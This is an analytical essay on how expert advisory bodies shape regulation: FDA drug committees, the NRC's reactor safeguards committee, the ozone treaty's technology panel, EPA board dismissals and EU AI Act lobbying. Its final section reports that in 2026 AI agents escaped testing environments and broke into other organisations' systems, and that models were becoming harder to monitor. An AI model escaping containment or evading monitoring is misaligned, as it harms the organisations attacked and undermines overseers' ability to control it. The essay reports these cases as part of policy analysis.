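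Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, studied 409 advisory committee meetings on drugs from 2010 to 2021. Of the 298 votes they could compare with a later FDA action, 262 (88 percent) matched it. For new drugs, the share that matched depended on how long after the vote they looked for an FDA action.

| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA agreed after one year | FDA agreed by November 2022 |
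|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| All votes except ties | 185 of 215 (86%) | 182 of 207 (88%) |

The last column leaves out eight votes that a later vote replaced.

The length of follow-up also affects whether the FDA appears stricter or more lenient than its committees. After one year, the FDA had withheld approval from 22 drugs that committees supported and had approved 8 that they opposed, so it was stricter in 73 percent of the disagreements, close to the 75 percent that Zhang and colleagues found. By November 2022, only 5 of the supported drugs still lacked approval, while 20 of the opposed drugs had it.

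Many of those late approvals probably did not overrule the committee. The median approval came 700 days after a negative vote, compared with 74 days after a positive one, and companies may have produced better evidence in the meantime. The FDA seldom showed the committee that evidence, and took only eight drugs back for a second vote. All eight received a positive second vote, six after a negative first vote, and the FDA approved them all.

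The one-year figures better reflect how the FDA decided on the evidence the committee saw. By that measure, the FDA approved about one in eight of the drugs its advisers had opposed.

For safety warnings, the measured rate of disagreement between the FDA and its committees depends heavily on the counting rules. Zhang and colleagues found disagreement after 13 of 27 meetings about new warnings, restrictions or withdrawals. In 12 of those cases, the FDA had not taken the recommended step within a year. Daval and colleagues, who allowed more time and covered only drugs, found disagreement in 3 of 26.

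More recent counts are mostly similar. Chaudhry and colleagues found 85 percent agreement. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies, cited in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*, put disagreement at 16 percent for 2020 to 2024 and at three of seven votes in 2025, which is too small a sample to establish a trend.

### Agreement without influence

The committee and the agency read the same trial results, so they would often agree even if neither influenced the other. Suppose each reaches the correct answer 94 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right in 0.94 × 0.94, or 88.4 percent, of cases and both wrong in 0.06 × 0.06, or 0.4 percent, so they will agree about 89 percent of the time.

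The committee's influence depends on what FDA officials thought before the meeting. Let *m* be the share of cases in which they already leaned toward the committee's view, and *s* the share of the remaining cases in which the committee changed their minds. Agreement is then *m* + (1 − *m*)*s*. Committees with very different influence can have the same 88 percent agreement rate, as these invented figures for 100 drugs show.

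| Officials already agreed | Officials leaned the other way | Committee changed their minds | Final agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | 12 | 0 | 88 |
| 85 | 15 | 3 | 88 |
| 40 | 60 | 48 | 88 |

Only the drugs on which officials and advisers initially disagreed can show whether a committee has power. Published votes identify the cases in which officials kept their position. Cases in which officials deferred to the committee look like ordinary agreement, unless a researcher can find out what the agency's reviewers thought before the meeting.

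Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the high agreement: advisers persuade the FDA, advisers predict what the FDA already intended, or the FDA organises committees to favour the result it wants. There is some support for persuasion, because the FDA tends to call a committee when an application raises a hard question, and two independent readers should agree less often on hard questions than on easy ones. But the agency also chooses the members and words the question, so it could influence the result.

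Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA disagreed with its committees more often when the committee was divided. Officials may give more weight to a united committee. Or ambiguous data may have both split the committee and left officials free to read the evidence either way. Members' conflicts of interest, press coverage and statements by public speakers were not measurably associated with disagreement.

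### Aducanumab

The best-known disagreement concerned aducanumab, a drug Biogen developed for Alzheimer's disease. It removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Biogen stopped two large trials in March 2019 after an early analysis predicted failure. Fuller data from one trial later suggested that a high dose slightly slowed patients' decline, but the other trial still showed no benefit.

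In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 through accelerated approval, which lets it rely on a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. It used the removal of amyloid, which it had not asked the committee to judge as a basis for approval.

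Three committee members resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard, co-authored the study by Daval and colleagues, which grew out of the controversy. AJMC reported that Joseph Daval told a conference session the FDA had approved drugs over such objections about once a year.

The committee failed to stop the approval of aducanumab, but its public vote gave doctors and insurers a reason to doubt the drug. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, limited coverage to patients in clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024. The advisers may have affected the drug's use more than its legal status.

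### How the FDA uses committees in 2026

The FDA can avoid a public disagreement with an advisory committee by not convening it. Committees reviewed over half of newly approved drugs in 2010 and 6 percent in 2021. The agency used them even less under the second Trump administration. Public Citizen's *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook* counts 41 days of FDA committee meetings in 2024 and 15 in 2025. The health department also closed 75 advisory committees in 2025, including the successor to the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee.

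George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, defended a move away from having expert committees review individual drugs. He thought committees would be more useful on general questions, such as which outcomes a trial for a particular disease should measure, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. That could improve many trials at once, but it would also remove the kind of public vote that made the aducanumab decision awkward for the agency.

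Between July 2025 and April 2026, the FDA held no advisory committee meetings on drug applications. BioSpace's *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'* quoted consultants who blamed staff shortages, leadership turnover and tighter limits on people with industry ties. Meanwhile, the FDA tried less formal "expert panels", which critics called one-sided. RAPS reported that Daval and Kesselheim questioned whether these panels complied with the law on advisory committees.

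When meetings on drug applications resumed on 30 April 2026, the cancer committee voted 6–3 against camizestrant, a breast cancer drug. The trial had tested whether doctors should switch treatment as soon as a blood test finds a resistance mutation, before scans show the cancer growing. Members were concerned about the trial's design and the lack of data on overall survival, according to Targeted Oncology's *FDA's ODAC Votes Against Camizestrant in Advanced Breast Cancer* (2026).

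The FDA granted accelerated approval in September but required further studies, acknowledging in *FDA Grants Accelerated Approval to a New Breast Cancer Treatment* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed a meaningful benefit from switching early. Its officials were more willing than most of the committee to let patients use the drug while researchers gathered more evidence, a choice that medical knowledge alone cannot settle.

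Counting how often the FDA follows its panels can also mislead when panel members already favour one outcome. Three years before a July meeting on peptides, the FDA had stopped specialist pharmacies from making four of these substances because of safety concerns. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, favoured them. Perrone (2026), in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*, reported before the meeting that some of their promoters would sit on the panel. The panel then narrowly backed wider use of all four, although Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, noted that they lacked rigorous testing. If the FDA lifts its restrictions, these votes will be counted as four more agreements between the agency and its experts.

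In *FDA Launches Nationwide Effort to Expand Scientific Expertise and Consumer Voices* (30 September 2026), the agency still called committees "a cornerstone" of its process and invited applications for vacant seats.

### Public letters on reactor safety

In 1956, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reported doubts that it had enough information to call Fermi 1, a planned reactor near Detroit, safe for the public. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, withheld the report from the public and issued a construction permit. Congress responded in 1957 by writing the committee into law and requiring it to publish its reports on licence applications. Part of Fermi 1's fuel melted in 1966, though without a serious release of radiation.

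The committee now advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which appoints up to 15 members for four-year terms. The law, as quoted in NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, requires it to advise on "the hazards of proposed or existing reactor facilities" and on proposed safety standards. Members question the applicant and NRC staff, mostly in public, and send the commission a letter with their conclusions. NRC staff normally answer in writing. The law makes the committee's report part of the public licence record, except for classified material, so the commissioners may reject the advice but cannot hide it as their predecessors did.

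Counting agreements, as the FDA studies do, would be less informative for reactors. FDA advisers usually meet after the trials are over, whereas a reactor may still be only a design when its committee meets. The applicant can change the design or add an analysis after the committee's early questions, and a favourable final letter may not reveal that concession. A high rate of agreement can therefore understate a committee's influence as well as overstate it.

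In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the minimum the law requires. The White House's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* requires the committee's reviews of permits and licences to focus on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". The committee will take on other work only if the commissioners direct it to, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Safety Panel Trims Agenda After New Order*, a summary of an official notice for the committee's July 2026 meeting.

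The Trump administration wants faster licensing, and E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence* describes new 18-month deadlines for reviewing reactor designs. Concentrating on novel issues could save time with little loss when the NRC already understands a design well. But Lyman, a critic quoted by Government Executive (2025), pointed out that the committee had recently added members and expertise because companies were proposing new kinds of reactor. The law still protects the committee's existence and its licence reviews, but gives weaker protection to its freedom to investigate problems without a request from the NRC.

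### Industry engineers and the ozone treaty

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and halons, which damage the ozone layer. The governments that negotiated it needed knowledge that companies held. Atmospheric chemists could explain the damage, but few knew how to clean a circuit board or cool a supermarket without these chemicals. Many of the engineers who did know worked for companies that made or used the chemicals.

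The Montreal Protocol required its member governments to review its limits on ozone-depleting chemicals at least every four years from 1990, with help from expert panels. The United Nations began setting up the panels in 1988, according to *Assessment Panels*, a UN history. The technology and economics panels soon merged into the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, whose committees each covered a group of uses for the chemicals, such as refrigeration, foams or firefighting. Engineers from industry served alongside officials, academics and consultants.

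The solvent specialists identified ways to clean electronics with water or citrus-based solvents, and soldering methods that left nothing to clean off. The firefighting specialists found that users released much of their halon in tests and training. By ending those releases and recycling existing stocks, users could cover the few tasks for which halon had no substitute.

In 1989 the Montreal Protocol's technology experts told governments that cutting CFCs by about 95 percent by 2000 was technically feasible. At the time, the treaty required only a 50 percent cut. In 1990 the governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for richer countries to 1996.

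Other pressures pushed the same way. Scientists had linked CFCs to the Antarctic ozone hole, and DuPont, the largest producer, had announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. The engineers' distinctive contribution was to weaken the objection that industry had no alternatives. They also had a reason to be candid, because governments had already committed to cuts and a company that used CFCs gained more from learning to replace them than from insisting it could not. A company that sold a substitute might profit from a faster phase-out.

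Those incentives could still lead an engineer to distort advice by favouring an employer's product or exaggerating how hard it is to replace an old one. The treaty's governments limited the panel's role. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, it gives technical information and, on request, technical recommendations, but it "does not recommend policy". In Pielke's terms, the panel is supposed to be an honest broker even though its members have interests of their own.

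In 2012 the governments adopted fuller rules on disclosure and conflicts of interest. In the decision, as recorded by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, they noted that the UN climate panel had set up a conflict-of-interest committee. Members now declare their interests every year. One co-chair, Marta Pizano, disclosed frequent consulting work for the agencies that carry out the treaty and dealings with users of the pesticide methyl bromide. Pizano also co-chairs the technical committee on methyl bromide. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat publishes such declarations so that governments can judge the advice with its source in mind. The FDA relies more on excluding people with conflicts, which protects better against bias but can leave a committee short of people who know the product.

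### Closing an office, replacing a panel

Politicians who dislike advice can also remove the people who give it. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study technical questions for its members. A board of six Democrats and six Republicans from both chambers oversaw its work, and its reports generally compared policy options without choosing one. The office produced about 750 publications on subjects from acid rain to missile defence.

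Republicans won control of both chambers of Congress in 1994 and promised to shrink government, starting with Congress itself. Critics called the Office of Technology Assessment slow and said other bodies could do its work. Some conservatives also resented its sceptical reports on President Reagan's plan for missile defence in space. Supporters from both parties tried to save the office, but Congress ended its funding, about $22 million a year, and it closed in September 1995. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, but its legal mandate and balanced board could not keep it open without funding.

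Federal law requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to have a Science Advisory Board and a Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, but politicians have changed who sits on them. In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, who headed the EPA under President Trump, barred scientists with EPA research grants from the agency's committees. He said the grants compromised their independence, but he did not bar employees of companies the agency regulates. The rule pushed out university researchers until a federal court struck it down in 2020. In 2018 the EPA also disbanded a group of specialists who were helping the clean air committee review limits on soot.

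President Biden's EPA head, Michael Regan, dismissed the members of both committees in March 2021, saying he wanted to restore scientific integrity. The second Trump administration dismissed their replacements in January 2025. Some had two or three years left in their terms, according to Inside Climate News' *Reset or Purge?*. According to the dismissal email, quoted in The Hill's *EPA dismisses clean air, science advisory boards*, the action "emphasizes the importance" of the two committees. EPA later said it wanted to reverse the committees' politicisation under Biden.

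The EPA named a new clean air committee in March 2026 and a new Science Advisory Board in April, more than a year after the dismissals. *EPA Chief Zeldin Names New Members of Science Advisory Board* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026) reported that 21 of the board's 37 new members came from universities and five from industry. Two worked for Chemours, a chemical manufacturer. *Zeldin rebuilds Science Advisory Board* (Guillén, 2026) also noted that the members included a prominent critic of mainstream climate science.

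The fight over seats also has a legal cause. A lawyer writing on Mondaq argues that judges give so much weight to the clean air committee's advice that an EPA rule consistent with it will usually survive a lawsuit. An administration that chooses the members can therefore make its own rules easier to defend. But judges defer to the committee because they believe it is independent, and that becomes harder to believe each time an administration replaces all the members.

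### What protects a standing committee

| Body | Who appoints the members | When decision makers must consult it |
|---|---|---|
| FDA drug committees | The FDA | Before approving a wholly new drug, unless the agency explains why not |
| Reactor safeguards committee | The NRC | On every application to build or operate a power reactor |
| Ozone technology panel | The treaty's member governments | At least every four years, and whenever those governments request a report |

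A law that requires an agency to consult a committee is stronger than one that lets the agency explain why it didn't. Since 2007, US law has required the FDA to refer each wholly new drug to a committee or give its reasons for not doing so, yet the share of new drugs that committees review has fallen sharply. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), by contrast, cannot skip its reactor committee's review by giving reasons.

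Fixed terms did not protect the EPA's advisers, because the official who appointed them could also dismiss them. The ozone panel's senior members are harder to remove because a meeting of nearly 200 governments appoints them, so a new president in one country cannot replace them alone. Few national committees could copy that arrangement. Even in the European Union, the European Commission alone selects the members of the Scientific Panel on AI. A national law could instead divide appointments among several institutions and allow dismissal only for misconduct. The committee would still need a budget that its critics could not easily cut, which the Office of Technology Assessment never had.

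## Who shaped the European Union's rules for advanced AI models?

National governments that hoped to build up their own AI companies narrowed the European Union's AI Act in 2023. Technical experts gained more power when the European Commission, the EU's executive, later asked them to write a Code of Practice for applying the Act to advanced models. Their Code brought back some of the outside testing that lawmakers had left out of the Act. Companies won concessions on copyright and discrimination during the drafting.

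Much of the evidence about lobbying comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that wants to restrict technology companies' access to EU institutions. It uses freedom of information requests to obtain unpublished documents. These can show what a company asked for and when, but the group infers why officials changed a text, and it usually concludes that the companies were responsible.

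### The High-Level Expert Group

In June 2018 the Commission appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked them for ethics guidelines. They came from universities, civil society groups and companies, including Google, IBM, SAP and Bosch. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member, counted only four ethicists and said the other 48 came above all from industry. Corporate Europe Observatory, in *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), also called the group "dominated by industry representatives", but didn't give a count by sector.

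Metzinger and a colleague from the online retailer Zalando had the job of drafting "red lines", things that nobody should do with AI in Europe. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons, government scoring of citizens, and AI that people can no longer understand or control. Metzinger wrote in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019 that the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, formerly of Nokia, asked whether they could delete the word "non-negotiable". By his account, industry representatives, and other members who wanted a positive vision of AI, then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines" as well.

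The published guidelines are consistent with this account, since they list citizen scoring and autonomous weapons only as "critical concerns". Metzinger is the main source for who demanded the change and why.

The guidelines were voluntary, so softening them didn't change any law. The AI Act later banned some forms of social scoring, one of Metzinger's red lines, but excluded military AI entirely. Corporate Europe Observatory writes that nobody took Metzinger's proposal on AI beyond human control seriously at the time.

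### How Parliament's rules for models shrank

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft sorted AI by use, proposing to ban a few uses, set strict conditions for "high-risk" ones such as hiring, and leave most others alone. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, did not fit this scheme because the model behind it could serve almost any use. Lawmakers had to decide whether to regulate the model itself, which the EU now calls a general-purpose AI model.

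The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, both had to approve the text. In March 2023 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led Parliament's work on the Act, proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Members of Parliament registered 67 meetings about AI that month, the most intense lobbying of the year, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023).

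By June Parliament had settled on a milder approach, in which general-purpose systems would not be high-risk by default but developers of "foundation models" would have duties of their own. Corporate Europe Observatory attributes this change to the lobbying. The first proposal had also met resistance inside Parliament, where Axel Voss, a member of the largest party group, objected that it would cover many activities that were not risky at all.

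Scientists clearly influenced how the Act defines advanced AI models. Researchers at Stanford had coined the term "foundation model" and defined it partly by training "using self-supervision at scale", in which a model learns from raw data that people have not labelled. Parliament largely followed their definition. The final Act drops the term, but its definition of a general-purpose AI model still contains the phrase about self-supervision.

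Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiated behind closed doors. In October 2023 they were considering a top tier for "very capable" models, with regular checks by independent auditors. In a paper dated four days before the press reported the plan, Microsoft urged governments to regulate only the most capable models. Google lobbied against the top tier. In November France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models and proposed codes of conduct instead, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting.

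The two sides reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks. Lawmakers changed the text as follows.

| Subject | Parliament's text, June 2023 | The Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing and reducing risks | Duty for all foundation models | Duty only for models with "systemic risk" |
| Independent experts | Suggested as a way to assess risks and test models | Absent from the article on developers' safety duties |
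| Reporting serious incidents | No specific duty for foundation models | Duty for models with systemic risk |
| Training data | Summary of copyrighted material, for generative models | Summary of all training content, plus a copyright policy, for nearly all general-purpose models |
| Freely released models | Same duties as other models | Exempt from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk |

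The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) complained that only GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, met this threshold. Many newer models have since passed it, so the concession has shrunk.

No single group got everything it asked for. France, Germany and Italy wanted no binding rules for models but had to accept some. Google and Microsoft asked governments to remove the copyright disclosures, but these came to cover more models. Microsoft also asked them to remove "references to independent experts", and the result matched that request. The US government had suggested a weaker change, requiring the experts to be only "sufficiently" independent.

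### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and their governments

The French and German governments changed the negotiations more than any company could have alone, but it is harder to explain why they took the position they did.

Mistral AI, a French developer, was a few months old and had 22 employees. Its main lobbyist, Cédric O, had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs, and France's ethics authority had barred him from lobbying his former colleagues in government. In 2022, while in office, O had said Europe needed more AI regulation. At Mistral he argued that the proposed rules would in effect ban European language models, and he helped organise an open letter from 150 companies.

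Representatives of Mistral and another start-up, Dust, also dined with President Macron. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, later wrote that he had said something one week and seen "the highest instance of the state" make an announcement based on it the next. This is unusually direct testimony of influence, though Polu had reason to be proud of that influence.

The German developer Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory reports. In its lobbying papers, the company argued that the law should cover uses of AI, not the models themselves. The German government took the same position, as OpenAI and then Microsoft had done earlier. Microsoft told the Commission in March that regulation should focus on applications.

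The documents show that the companies had access, that they asked for less regulation of models, and that their governments then sought it. They don't show what the governments would have done otherwise. France wanted its own AI industry, and a German ministry memo of April 2023 had already recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI. A government with those aims might have opposed Parliament's text without any lobbying, but it would still have needed someone to explain which clauses would hurt, which the start-ups were in a position to do.

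Mistral and Aleph Alpha were both satisfied with the outcome. Arthur Mensch of Mistral called the final Act "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's Jonas Andrulis spoke of "significant improvements on the finish line". In February 2024 Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral, which led some members of Parliament to ask whether Mistral had been lobbying on Microsoft's behalf. The deal is weak evidence of that because it was announced after the negotiations, and both Mistral and Microsoft already wanted lighter rules for models.

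### 78 percent or 86 percent?

Corporate Europe Observatory has published two figures for the corporate share of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023. One of them, 86 percent, comes from *Byte by byte*, published that November. Of the 97 meetings it counts, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics or research institutes. *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, a Social Europe article based on the same research, says the figure covers the year "so far".

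In March 2024 the group published the 78 percent figure for 2023, without giving the number of meetings or explaining why it differed from the 86 percent. A full year's data could account for the difference. If there were 30 more meetings late in the year and half were with companies, the corporate total would be 99 of 127, or 78 percent. This is only one possible explanation, and the group may also have changed how it classified meetings. The 86 percent is the better figure to quote because readers can see what went into it.

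Neither percentage measures influence, but senior officials held only one meeting with academics, so they made little use of this channel to hear from independent scientists. Members of Parliament also met mostly with business, in two-thirds of their registered meetings (185 of 277), up from 56 percent in 2019–2022.

### Thirteen experts write a code

The Act left the details for general-purpose models to a Code of Practice. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that refuse must show in another way that they comply with the Act. According to Kroet, in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, the Commission appointed 13 independent experts to draft the Code, starting in September 2024, and about 1,000 participants gave feedback.

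The drafters included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI scientists, and Rishi Bommasani, lead author of the Stanford paper on foundation models. Marietje Schaake, who had argued for keeping chief executives away from regulation, led the group on how developers should manage risk internally. The experts controlled the drafts, but the Commission and a board of national officials had to approve the final text.

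Companies that make general-purpose models could also attend separate workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. Fifteen of the invited companies, nearly half, were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, reports that other participants submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on them, and officials normally considered the top ten. During meetings, these participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments. Sources told the investigators that promised minutes of the company workshops were never circulated. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

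The campaigners called this privileged access. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, denied it, telling Kroet that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity "through the same channels". The second claim is hard to reconcile with workshops that only one group could attend. Google also complained, saying that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. They did outnumber the developers, but a developer in a small workshop can say far more than one of several hundred people in an online plenary.

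The practical case for separate meetings was that the drafters needed to know how developers test models, and developers might not discuss security weaknesses in front of competitors and hundreds of strangers. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain described the arrangement as a possible compromise, because the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society at all. The practical case supports closed sessions on technical facts, but it is a poor reason to keep the minutes from the other participants.

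The companies also had an advantage because the Commission wanted them to sign, and a Code without major developers' signatures would have been embarrassing. Meta's chief lobbyist said early on that the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. A civil society representative described the drafters' problem as giving companies "enough to get them to sign". No scientist or rights group could make a comparable threat, and the drafting continued after Reporters Without Borders walked out.

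### One clause on discrimination

The Code's treatment of "large-scale, illegal discrimination" shows how closely the text matched companies' requests and how hard it is to prove that those requests caused the change.

In the second draft, of December 2024, the drafters listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers of the most capable models would have to assess and reduce. Developers could choose whether to examine the risks on a separate list, called "additional risks for consideration". Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for large-scale discrimination to be moved to this optional list.

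In the third draft, of March 2025, the drafters moved it there. Developers would need to consider such a risk only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a rights organisation, objected that developers would decide for themselves what was foreseeable.

The final Code, of July 2025, came out between the two drafts. It names four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess:

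- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The Code does not list discrimination among the systemic risks that every signatory must assess. But signatories must also consider a wider set of possible harms, including harms to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination, and identify any that amount to systemic risks. After doing so, a company may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination.

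Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the technology companies "got their way". The order of events and the direction of the change are consistent with this conclusion. The identical wording proves that the two companies coordinated with each other, but not that they influenced the drafters.

The drafters also had a legal reason to make the change. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and the third draft uses the same phrase. A weak model can discriminate in hiring as easily as a strong one, so a careful lawyer might have doubted that discrimination met the definition. The companies argued that the draft went beyond the Act, and the drafters may have agreed. If so, the companies still influenced the rule, but Carpenter and Moss would not call it capture unless the change also moved the rule away from the public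 interest.

The copyright rules changed in a similar way. The third draft reduced a duty to check other people's datasets for copyright problems to "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information", and the final version dropped the duty. A source at a non-profit that followed the drafting told the campaigners that companies had also resisted outside evaluation and risk reduction, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

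### The safety duties that survived

Under the Act, developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The experts made these general duties specific. A signatory must decide in advance what level of risk it will accept and what it will do as a model approaches that level. It must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days, and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two.

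The most important addition is a requirement for independent testing. Signatories must have qualified outside evaluators examine a systemic-risk model, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the signatories have searched and found nobody suitable. The legislators had left independent experts out of the matching article of the Act, as Microsoft wanted. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) also find in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Code requires extensive measures against malicious misuse, which gets relatively little attention in the Act.

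This is the best evidence in the European case that technical experts shaped a rule. They controlled the draft, they went further than politicians had, and at least some companies disliked what they added. However, the leading developers had already adopted similar voluntary safety policies, so the duties probably burdened them less than strict copyright rules would have. The experts may have succeeded partly because the companies were fighting harder against other rules.

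By early August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the EU's code of practice, Google had committed to sign it and Meta had refused, according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha also signed. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, not those on transparency and copyright.

### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

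In April 2025 Bloomberg reported that the US government's mission to the EU had pressed the Commission to pause the Act. In July the heads of large European companies called for a two-year "clock-stop" on the Act and its Code. In November the Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. It explained that the technical standards companies would need were not ready.

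The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026. The change postpones duties for high-risk uses of AI:

| Type of high-risk AI | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for uses such as hiring, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The companies therefore got a delay of 12 to 16 months in the rules for high-risk AI, rather than the two years they had asked for. They got no delay for the most advanced models. The duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, as scheduled.

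Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the wider Omnibus with companies' lobbying papers and concluded that it followed their key messages, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU* (2026). Such comparisons tend to overstate influence, as Dür warned, and the Commission had its own motive. It had made competitiveness a priority after a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, who called European technology rules "onerous". Late standards were also a real difficulty, though one participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that big technology companies' staff and paid consultants led much of the standards work.

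Companies had the means to make their case. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* cites the campaign groups' analysis of the EU's lobbying register, which puts the industry's lobbying spending at €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023. The groups also estimate that 890 full-time lobbyists work on technology policy in Brussels.

### The Scientific Panel

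On 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed 60 experts to a Scientific Panel that helps it enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Company representatives can sit on a separate Advisory Forum alongside academics and civil society groups, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The earlier High-Level Expert Group had included all of these groups in a single body.

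The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars panel members from working for an AI provider, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence, at any time during their two-year terms. Members must declare any interest that could reasonably appear to compromise them, including relevant interests of close family, and the Commission publishes the declarations. Past employment does not disqualify anyone. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, for example, used to work at OpenAI. The ban also does not expressly cover a member whose employer, such as a university or testing organisation, takes money from a developer, so that has to be handled through the declaration.

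The Commission may replace members who resign or who break the rules on independence and confidentiality. They are therefore better protected than the American environmental advisers whom successive administrations removed at will. But their terms are short, and the Commission decides whom to reappoint.

Four of the 60 had also helped draft the Code: Bengio, Markus Anderljung, Céline Castets-Renard and Matthias Samwald. They know what the text was meant to achieve, which should help when a developer proposes a self-serving reading of it, but they may also be slow to notice its flaws.

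The panel's strongest power is to send a formal warning, called a qualified alert, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The alert works in three steps.

1. Members decide to prepare an alert about a possible systemic risk. They do not need a request from the Commission.
2. At least half the panel plus one, or 31 members if all 60 seats are filled, vote to issue it with reasons.
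3. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide whether to act. It can demand information, evaluate the model, require changes or close the alert.

The panel can also ask the Commission to request documents from a company if a third of the panel's members authorise it. The AI Office then judges whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and must give reasons if it refuses. The regulation does not require the Office to explain why it closed an alert. Like an FDA committee, the panel does not make the decision, though its warnings can be awkward to ignore.

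### The first enforcement case

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of testing environments and broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. The European Commission says the subjects were loss of control, whether people can still monitor models, and AI that improves itself. Metzinger's colleagues had dismissed loss of control in 2019.

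The meeting had a modest result. The panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from the two companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether it affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their safety practices. It is unclear how many of these questions officials would have asked without the panel. On the day of the meeting, the German news report *KI-Angriffe* (2026) already described a request to both companies. By late November the Commission had asked for further details, including on reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

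The companies under investigation provide the answers. In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises, three policy groups and researchers including Stuart Russell warned that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to independently check claims about computing power and test results.

By 6 December 2026, the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said publicly only that it was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

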